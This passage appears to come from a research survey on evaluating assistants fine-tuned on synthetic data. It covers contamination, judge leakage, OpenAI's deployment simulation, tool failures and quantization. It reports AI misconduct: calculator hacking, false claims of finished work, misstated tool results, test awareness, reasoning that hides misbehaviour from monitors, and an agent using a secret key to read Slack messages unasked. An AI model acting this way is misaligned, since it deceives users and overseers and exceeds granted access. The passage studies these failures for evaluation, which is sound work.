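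The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Reworded ZebraLogic logic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewording lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Reworded MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something more general in that case. Spiesberger and colleagues also mention the fair objection that if training covers every common task, users may not care how well the model would do on unfamiliar ones. The broadband company might accept this argument for refund questions, but not for faults that nobody has listed.

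For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used a better filter. It matched training examples to test questions using both n-grams and embeddings, then used a judge model to check whether each suspicious match revealed the test question. In a trial with deliberately disguised questions from two benchmarks, the judge detected 87.5% of the questions from one and 79.1% from the other, with one false alarm. The filter removed 20,671 examples from the real training data.

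These examples made up 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked. Most developers report the share of contaminated documents, which can be low even when the share of affected test items is much higher. NVIDIA adds that contamination can produce a worse model, because developers use benchmark scores to decide which checkpoint to keep.

### Judges related to the generator

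Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often have a language model judge the answers. This creates a different problem if the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the trained copies against one another.

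For students A and B, let $w_A$ be A's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and let $m_A$ be the average of that rate and its win rate when B's teacher is the judge. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A-m_A}{m_A}+\frac{w_B-m_B}{m_B}\right).$$

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with the other. For students of Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%.

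The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, but those judges could still be biased. The score measures only disagreement between two judges, so any bias they share cancels out.

Leakage was weaker when the relationship was more distant:

| Relationship between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
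| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Preference training on the generator's choices, instead of SFT on its text, produced a score of only 5.2%.

The inherited habits described earlier seem to be responsible. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges apparently couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, since they performed at about chance when asked to identify them. Leakage was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming.

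*Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges show a similar bias toward models of the same family, even when no judge rates its own text. Judges assign a higher probability to text from their own family, and this familiarity accounts for about 61% of the advantage they give it. Familiarity could also explain Schaffelder and Gatt's finding that an untuned model preferred its own summaries.

The danger for the broadband company is using a single model to write the dialogues, filter them and judge the finished assistant. If the model often used the opening "I completely understand your frustration" when writing the dialogues, it would probably also score that opening highly as the judge.

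### How to keep a benchmark informative

Defenders of benchmarks answer these objections by keeping the test different in kind from the training data, replacing old items, and choosing judges with no connection to the model that generated the data.

Keeping training data different from the test takes more than removing copies of test questions. *MiST* (2026), which trains models for cybersecurity, generated no multiple-choice questions because most of its tests are multiple choice. Its models therefore couldn't raise their scores just by learning the format. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the main score rises and the second doesn't, the improvement is probably narrow.

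New questions can't have leaked into older training data. *CoEval* (2026) generates them for each evaluation and has judges from several model families score the answers. But generated questions may have the same gaps as generated training data. If the broadband company generated both from its list of 40 problems, the assistant could score 100% without being trained or tested on a router that fails in the rain. Using real customers' questions avoids this problem. New questions also make scores from different months hard to compare, so the company would have to run the previous assistant on them too.

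It is hard to find a judge unrelated to the models that wrote the training data. NVIDIA used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to judge a test of office work, and Chinese models to write much of its training data. Yet Ko and colleagues found that text from recent Kimi and DeepSeek models closely resembled Claude's and GPT's, so a judge from a different company may still favor similar writing.

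Adding a second model to check the judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) finds that a checker from the same model family corrects only a fraction of the judge's errors, and that the best checker from another family depends on the type of bias.

Human ratings are the most direct remedy, and a fairly small number can help. Li and colleagues used a set of human-labeled comparisons to adjust a judge's scores. The adjustment reduced the gap between the judge's rate of mistakes in favor of its related students and its rate of mistakes against them from 17.8 points to 7.3. Telling the judge to be fair didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers, although removing their style had reduced leakage in the other experiment.

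Even a well-designed benchmark becomes less reliable when developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its assistant that are all 90% accurate, and tests each on 500 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and the company will mistake luck for improvement. It should set aside some recent customer questions, keep them from everyone who works on the data, and use them only after it has chosen a version to release.

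## The case for end-to-end testing on real conversations

Supporters of end-to-end testing want to run a new model on conversations as they happened, with the instructions, tools and serving software that users will get, and count what goes wrong. Even a benchmark built from real customers' questions tests the model without the rest of that system, on questions that somebody chose.

### Why benchmark scores may not predict behavior in use

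OpenAI set out this position in June 2026, along with a method called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that ordinary safety tests cover too little, use unrepresentative prompts and are easy to recognize as tests.

A benchmark suite covers only the faults that somebody has already thought of. If the broadband assistant starts promising engineer visits that it can't book, the company's suite won't show it until someone writes a test for false promises.

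Test prompts are unrepresentative because developers pick them for being difficult. The safety report, or system card, that OpenAI publishes with each major model includes results on Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 6.7% of these prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about violence. In ordinary use, the rates were 0.11% and 0.014%. The test rates were about 60 times and 1,200 times higher than these, and they wrongly ranked violence as the more common problem. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the scores as real-world rates, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know those rates.

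A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. In one reinforcement learning run described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

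Developers can add end-to-end testing without dropping benchmarks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for rare and severe dangers, such as the burning router, and simulation for faults common enough to appear in a sample of real conversations.

### Four ways to test on real use

Developers can bring real conversations into testing before, during or after a release:

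| Method | How it works | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new model answers messages from old conversations | How often faults would occur, before any user sees them | How users would react to the new answers |
| Shadow running | The new system gets copies of live messages, and its answers go only to a log | Behavior on current messages, plus delays and crashes | How users would react to the new answers |
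| Staged release | Staff or a small share of users get the new system first | Whole conversations, including complaints and abandoned chats | Faults too rare to occur in a small group |
| Monitoring | Software or people check answers after release | Rare faults, and changes in what users ask for | Faults in time to protect the first users they affect |

When an assistant can take actions, the shadow copy should be able to read accounts but not change them. Otherwise, if a customer asks the broadband company for a refund, the old and new systems could both issue one.

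OpenAI now combines several of these methods. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a sequence that starts with isolated research environments, continues with use by staff and ends with public release. Before GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the company first restricted its internal use, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

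Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks all external use of Astra with tools for misaligned behavior, at "significant compute cost". The company also publishes some of the faults it observes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Counts from real use can also reveal habits that look harmless, as they did with the goblins.

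### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Deployment simulation is a form of replay with a forecast attached. When GPT-5.4 was due to replace GPT-5.2, for example, the procedure had six steps:

1. The team chose user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and cut off everything after each one. The remaining text, called a prefix, could include many earlier turns.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next answer to each prefix, in conditions meant to resemble those in ChatGPT.
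3. An automated auditor searched the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that the team wasn't already tracking.
4. The team updated its list of faults and froze a grader for each one. A grader here is a prompt that tells another model, GPT-5 Thinking, what to look for in the last answer.
5. The share of answers that each grader flagged became the forecast for that fault.
6. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the team compared the results with the forecasts.

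The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The team excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the measured rates don't describe all use of these models.

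The team tracked 20 categories for each model. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included falsely claiming to have finished work and asking for needless confirmation.

To measure how far a forecast $\hat r$ is from the real rate $r$, Williams and colleagues use the factor

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\frac{r}{\hat r}\right).$$

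If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. Measuring error as a ratio treats overestimates and underestimates equally and makes errors comparable between common and rare faults.

### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods. One used the Challenging Prompts results, which were available for nine content categories. The other assumed that each fault would be as common as it was with the previous model.

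Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine content categories became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

The results on the 13 cases somewhat understate how well the hard prompts worked. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew no disallowed answers from any model and so couldn't indicate a change. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, so neither was much better than guessing.

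By OpenAI's figures, the forecasts were off from the actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. Over 60 pairs, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast of no change would presumably also correlate strongly with the actual rates.

In a retrospective test, simulation also detected a new kind of fault. GPT-5.1 had introduced calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The team later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, and the audit detected the fault, so the method would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in this traffic. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because it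 rests on a single, fairly common fault.

### What the forecasts got wrong

Overall, simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior no better than the previous model's rates did. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the team's main hypothesis ($p=0.66$). The table shows three of the simulation's better forecasts and three of its worst, as rates per 100,000 answers.

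| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. The forecast indicated that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the fault, when it was about to become three times as common. The audit would have discovered this same fault in GPT-5.1, so a method can reveal a problem and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often it will occur.

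Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It forecast more accurately than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Many faults were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, which favors a forecast of no change.

But before a release, a developer knows only which categories the simulation predicts will change. In the published figures, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them. A predicted change of that size is a reason to investigate, but not yet a reliable basis for delaying or approving a release.

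The team registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The second set clearly beat the hard prompts, but still not the previous rate.

Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes. One had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that made the previous-rate method look worse by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, simulation beat the hard prompts in six of nine categories ($p=0.047$). They say nobody should treat this result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

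OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate afterward, but haven't yet done so.

A forecast can also match the final count exactly even if a grader is faulty, because the same graders produce both numbers. If one grader misses half of all fabricated facts, both numbers will be too low. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but several depend on the model's written reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive. Those graders would become less reliable if later models left such intentions out of their reasoning.

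### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because people talk to the new model differently or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release with prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations.

Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of a fault when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate after $X$ is released. The ratio of forecast to outcome is then

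$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}.$$

The model is the same in both factors on the right. The first factor compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulated environment. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one on the same kind of conversation. If the factors are 0.8 and 0.5, the forecast is 40% of the real rate. If they are 2 and 0.5, the two errors cancel out and the forecast matches the real rate.

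The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment contributed a factor of at least eight. The team suspects this was mainly because it generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed the problem.

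Changes in what people asked had a smaller effect. The rate of a fault often varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations available. But OpenAI also updated its standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation. The result also comes from models with broadly similar uses. If the broadband company newly lets its assistant cancel contracts, old conversations will contain few examples of customers using that feature.

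Simulating both models reduces the effect of an unrealistic environment on the comparison between them. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were much too low, but comparing them correctly suggested no large change. Comparing the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 with the real rate for GPT-5.2 would have wrongly suggested a substantial improvement.

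### Whether models can tell that it is a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model a whole transcript and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

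| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests included software tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model to deceive. The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for evaluations often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

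The first measure shows how recognizable a transcript is as an evaluation when a model is asked about it, not how often the model thinks about being tested while it works. SWE-bench, for example, was classified as an evaluation every time, but GPT-5.2's reasoning there never mentioned an alignment test, as expected for a test of coding ability. The other two measures are more relevant to behavior, but they miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

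The simulation in this comparison was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier answers don't sound like its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. That is a reasonable description of GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, but later results from coding agents are less reassuring.

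### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model produce the results that the tools would have returned. The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. It gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

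- the original conversation, so that the same call could get the same result, including any error messages
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% when it had all four kinds. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. The team had improved the prompts for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. A stronger judge might still find differences.

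OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

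This comparison is fairer than one between a simulated rate and a real one, because both models had the same tasks and simulated tools. But the simulation was less convincing than before. A judge model picked Astra's simulated ending over the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models.

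Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol over all tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test. The check isn't conclusive, because the monitor judges misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior the monitor missed.

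Replay still seems to produce less awareness of being tested than scenarios written for a test. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehavior in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo's tasks and measurements differ from OpenAI's, so only the large gap between their results is informative.

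### Testing without private conversations

The companies being tested hold the best data for this method. To find out what outsiders could do with public data, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their chats.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the graders for misaligned behavior didn't have it, the average error on those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

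The averages hide a serious weakness with agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the analysis with two more models and looked separately at six faults involving tools and long tasks, such as misstating what a tool did. The raw errors were about 37 times as large for these faults as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the dataset contains very little of this kind of work.

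Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of high-stakes misbehavior, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

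Since WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, the agreement may mean that both tests mainly measure common failings, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Using replay to test for the effects of synthetic data

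OpenAI's study compares successive model releases and does not show that synthetic data caused any fault. The releases may have differed in pre-training, rewards and standing instructions as well as fine-tuning data. For example, any of these differences could have caused the fall in needless requests for confirmation.

To isolate the effect of the generated dialogues, the broadband company could fine-tune one copy of its base model on them and another on the same number of answers by human agents, then have both continue the same real customer conversations. Both copies would use the same tools and instructions, so an unrealistic environment should affect them about equally. Training several copies on each dataset would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

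Testing on real conversations would show how the assistant responds to messages that the generator never wrote. To check for narrowing and stock phrases too, the company would have to draw several answers to each conversation prefix and compare all the answers with one another. OpenAI's method generates only one answer per prefix and grades each answer separately.

Replaying a single answer can still miss exposure bias, because the student continues from turns written by the old assistant or a human agent instead of its own. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but their old and new models came from the same series and probably wrote fairly similar answers. A small student model that replaces human agents may write very different ones. The company could have a model play the customer for the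 rest of the conversation, but this would bring generated customers back into the test. A staged release avoids that problem because real customers respond to what the student writes.

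## Which faults appear only in the assembled system

The broadband company's assistant could answer every benchmark question well and still disappoint customers in its first week. A benchmark gives the model a complete question in a fixed format, with a correct account record. On the help page, the same model has to work with three-word messages, whatever articles the search finds, and an account lookup that sometimes times out. It may also run with compressed weights on another company's software.

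Researchers have measured most of the resulting faults, but usually in models that they hadn't fine-tuned on synthetic data. These studies show that a fault occurs and how large it can be. The claim that synthetic data makes it worse is often an inference from what such data leaves out.

### Chat markers and system prompts

A chat template is the code that joins the system prompt and the messages into one string, with markers for each speaker. The training and serving software each apply a template, and the two templates can differ by a single character. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can seriously degrade a model in production, though it gives no figure. Laguna's developers rebuild the conversation after every generation step and check that the text exactly matches what the model saw in training. Unsloth's *Troubleshooting Inference*,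 the help page of a fine-tuning tool, says a wrong template is the most common reason a model works well in the tool but badly after export.

In published measurements, the template affects scores, but not in a predictable direction. *CaLLM* (2026) ran the same Gemma 3 model with two templates. The model scored 0.31 with the Alpaca template and 0.21 with Gemma's own on one set of tasks, but about the same with both on another set. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding each model's own chat template lowered accuracy on mathematics problems for all six models. A team that picks the best-scoring template for its benchmark may therefore be testing a format that its customers never get. Neither study fine-tuned a model in one format and served it in another. The closest test is by Yun and colleagues, who found that a mismatch mattered for some tasks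 but hardly for factual questions.

A system prompt can lower quality even if the model hasn't changed. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Repeatable tests found this fault only when they included the production prompt and the right tasks.

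### Short questions and missing answers

Generated questions tend to be longer than real ones and spread more evenly over the subject. Kucia and Gawlik's *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) measured the difference for a university chatbot in Warsaw that searches official pages before it answers. They generated 1,851 questions from those pages and collected 322 from students through a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions, some of which were as short as "Timetable?".

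The table shows how often the correct page was among the first five search results. Dense search compares embeddings, and hybrid search also matches keywords.

| Search setup | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

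The hybrid setup scored best on generated questions and had the largest gap on real ones. A developer who had only the generated questions would choose it and get a search eight times slower than the fastest setup, with no gain for students. The results for students weren't measurably worse either, since the difference between 0.527 and 0.545 is three questions out of 165.

Kucia and Gawlik also calculated the score for returning the same five most requested pages for every question. This scored 0.545 on the students' questions, and none of the three setups beat it. The comparison favors the fixed list, because the pages were chosen using the same questions that tested them. Even so, much of a respectable score can come from a few popular pages. The university calendar alone answered a quarter of the students' questions that had a known page.

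The other 157 student questions (49%) could not each be answered from a single page, because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague. Every generated question had an answer by construction, so that benchmark could not be used to test whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know. The student questions come from 89 survey respondents rather than usage logs, but an equally large random sample of generated questions gave nearly the same gap.

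*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used production logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia to measure how often a language model must rewrite or expand a query before the search finds anything. With generated queries, over 90% appeared to need this help. With real queries, a plain hybrid search returned at least one document 72.2% of the time, leaving 27.8% that needed help. A returned document doesn't necessarily contain the answer, but the generated queries clearly overstated the need for this expensive step.

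Keyword matching helped with short queries in Denmark but was useless for them in Warsaw. A likely reason is that an encyclopedia user types the name of a topic, which is often in the article, while a student's question about when the session ends may share no words with the calendar page. So there's no general correction for the gap between generated and real queries. The broadband company has to test on its own customers' messages, and a small sample can at least show how much shorter they are than the generated queries. In *CASTLE* (2026), which builds a search system for accommodation, queries of one or two words made up 15.6% of the seed data and 34.9% of real users' queries.

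Generated questions can still be good enough for some choices. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings from generated and human questions on four collections of documents. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If $A$ pairs of systems come in the same order on both tests and $D$ pairs come in opposite orders, then

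$$\tau=\frac{A-D}{A+D}.$$

When only the search settings varied, agreement was moderate to high on most scoring methods and averaged 0.84 on the best one. When the language model that wrote the answers varied, agreement was often low and sometimes negative, which means that the generated test put more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions posed a different kind of task and that their style favored certain models, but they didn't test either cause. They compared only four search settings and five models. Four settings form six pairs, so a single disagreement lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.67.

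This seems to conflict with the Warsaw result, where generated questions were a poor guide to search, probably because the two studies tested different changes to the search. Van Elburg and colleagues mostly varied how many passages it returned, and more passages usually helped with both kinds of question. Kucia and Gawlik compared search methods whose strengths depend on the length of the question.

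Models also tend to score higher on generated tests than on existing ones. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) found that scores on their generated benchmarks were 5.7% higher on average.

These studies test the search or the whole system. No published study seems to have measured how well a model trained on dialogues without help articles uses such articles later, which is the problem most specific to the broadband company. Such a model might ignore a retrieved article or trust an outdated one. To find out, the company could ask its assistant the same question with a correct article, an outdated one and an irrelevant one in turn, and compare the answers.

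### Tools that fail

In the broadband company's training dialogues, the account lookup always worked. A benchmark with equally reliable tools would not test how the model handles a failed lookup. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added failures to existing tests of customer service and tool use, including timeouts, expired credentials and outdated values. Scores fell in 69 of 70 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, by up to 46.7 percentage points. On a set of telecom support tasks, GLM-4.7 fell from 89.5% to 68.4%. The test was deliberately severe, since most tool calls had a 40% chance of failing until a limit was reached, and some of the smaller drops are within the noise.

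To try to fix the problem, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recover from failures and gave it advice, based on earlier runs, about when to retry or switch tools. With failing tools, it completed 40.8% of the tasks, against 20.1% for the original model. With working tools, it completed 63.9%, against 64.3% for the original, so a benchmark without tool failures would have shown almost no difference between them.

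Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2025), in *PALADIN*, blame agents' poor recovery from failed tool calls on training data that contain only successful ones. Their method trains agents on examples of failure and recovery, and lets them look up similar past failures while they work. It raised the recovery rate from 23.75% for ordinary agents to 89.86%. Because the method combines training with lookup, this result can't show how much of the gain came from the data.

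Agents are less likely to notice a failure that produces no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with at most one fault inserted per run. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%, they treated it as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without a fault, so the true detection rate for wrong values is probably lower than 58.8%. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

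An end-to-end test can miss this fault too. If the account tool returns last month's balance and the assistant repeats it, a grader who sees only the conversation will find nothing wrong, so the grader also needs the correct record.

An assistant can also make a visible failure worse by hiding it from the customer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a tool always fails and the final answer must report only what the model saw. If a test program crashes, for instance, the agent has no grounds to say that the tests passed. The broadband company's assistant would break this rule if it told a customer that a refund had gone through after the payment tool timed out.

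### Long conversations

Most benchmark questions contain the whole problem, but customers often reveal theirs a piece at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated this with 15 models and six kinds of task. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the models received a task in parts over a conversation instead of in a single full instruction. The models tended to make assumptions early, offer a final answer too soon and then rely on it.

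Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose any ability. If so, the remedy is to ask the customer better questions, not to use a stronger model. *MARS-Bench* (2025) gives some evidence that misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation. It presented identical sports commentary either as 20 turns or as one block of text, and most models did worse with 20 turns. The best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were exceptions. All these figures may overstate the problem for current models.

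No study seems to have measured whether fine-tuning on short generated dialogues makes long conversations worse. The broadband company has reason to worry about this, because its training dialogues stop at twelve turns and its serving software cuts old messages. It could test for the problem by comparing the assistant's answers at turns 5 and 25 with those of the model before fine-tuning.

Software that manages a long conversation can cause forgetfulness that doesn't come from the model. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well, so the tool lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. According to Anthropic, the change passed code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff, partly because the bug affected only sessions that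 had been idle.

### Compressed weights and serving software

Developers often save memory by quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fit in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) tested how this rounding affects a trait acquired through subliminal learning. They adapted the owl experiment to pandas and used students of a neutral teacher as controls. The table gives the average probability of "panda" when they asked the models for a favorite animal.

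| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, HQQ method | 4 bits, NF4 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of the panda teacher | 54% | 64% | 29% |
| Controls | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Students trained on text about pandas | 51% | 51% | 52% |

The two methods produced rounding errors of almost the same size, but one strengthened the hidden preference and the other weakened it. When the researchers shuffled one method's errors among neighboring weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size. The effect therefore depends on how the errors are arranged and can't be predicted from their size alone. Students that had learned the preference from explicit text barely changed. The experiment covers one animal and one 7-billion-parameter model, with two training runs of each kind, so it's too early to say that hidden traits are generally less stable. But it does show that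 testing a model at 16 bits can give the wrong result for the version that runs at 4 bits.

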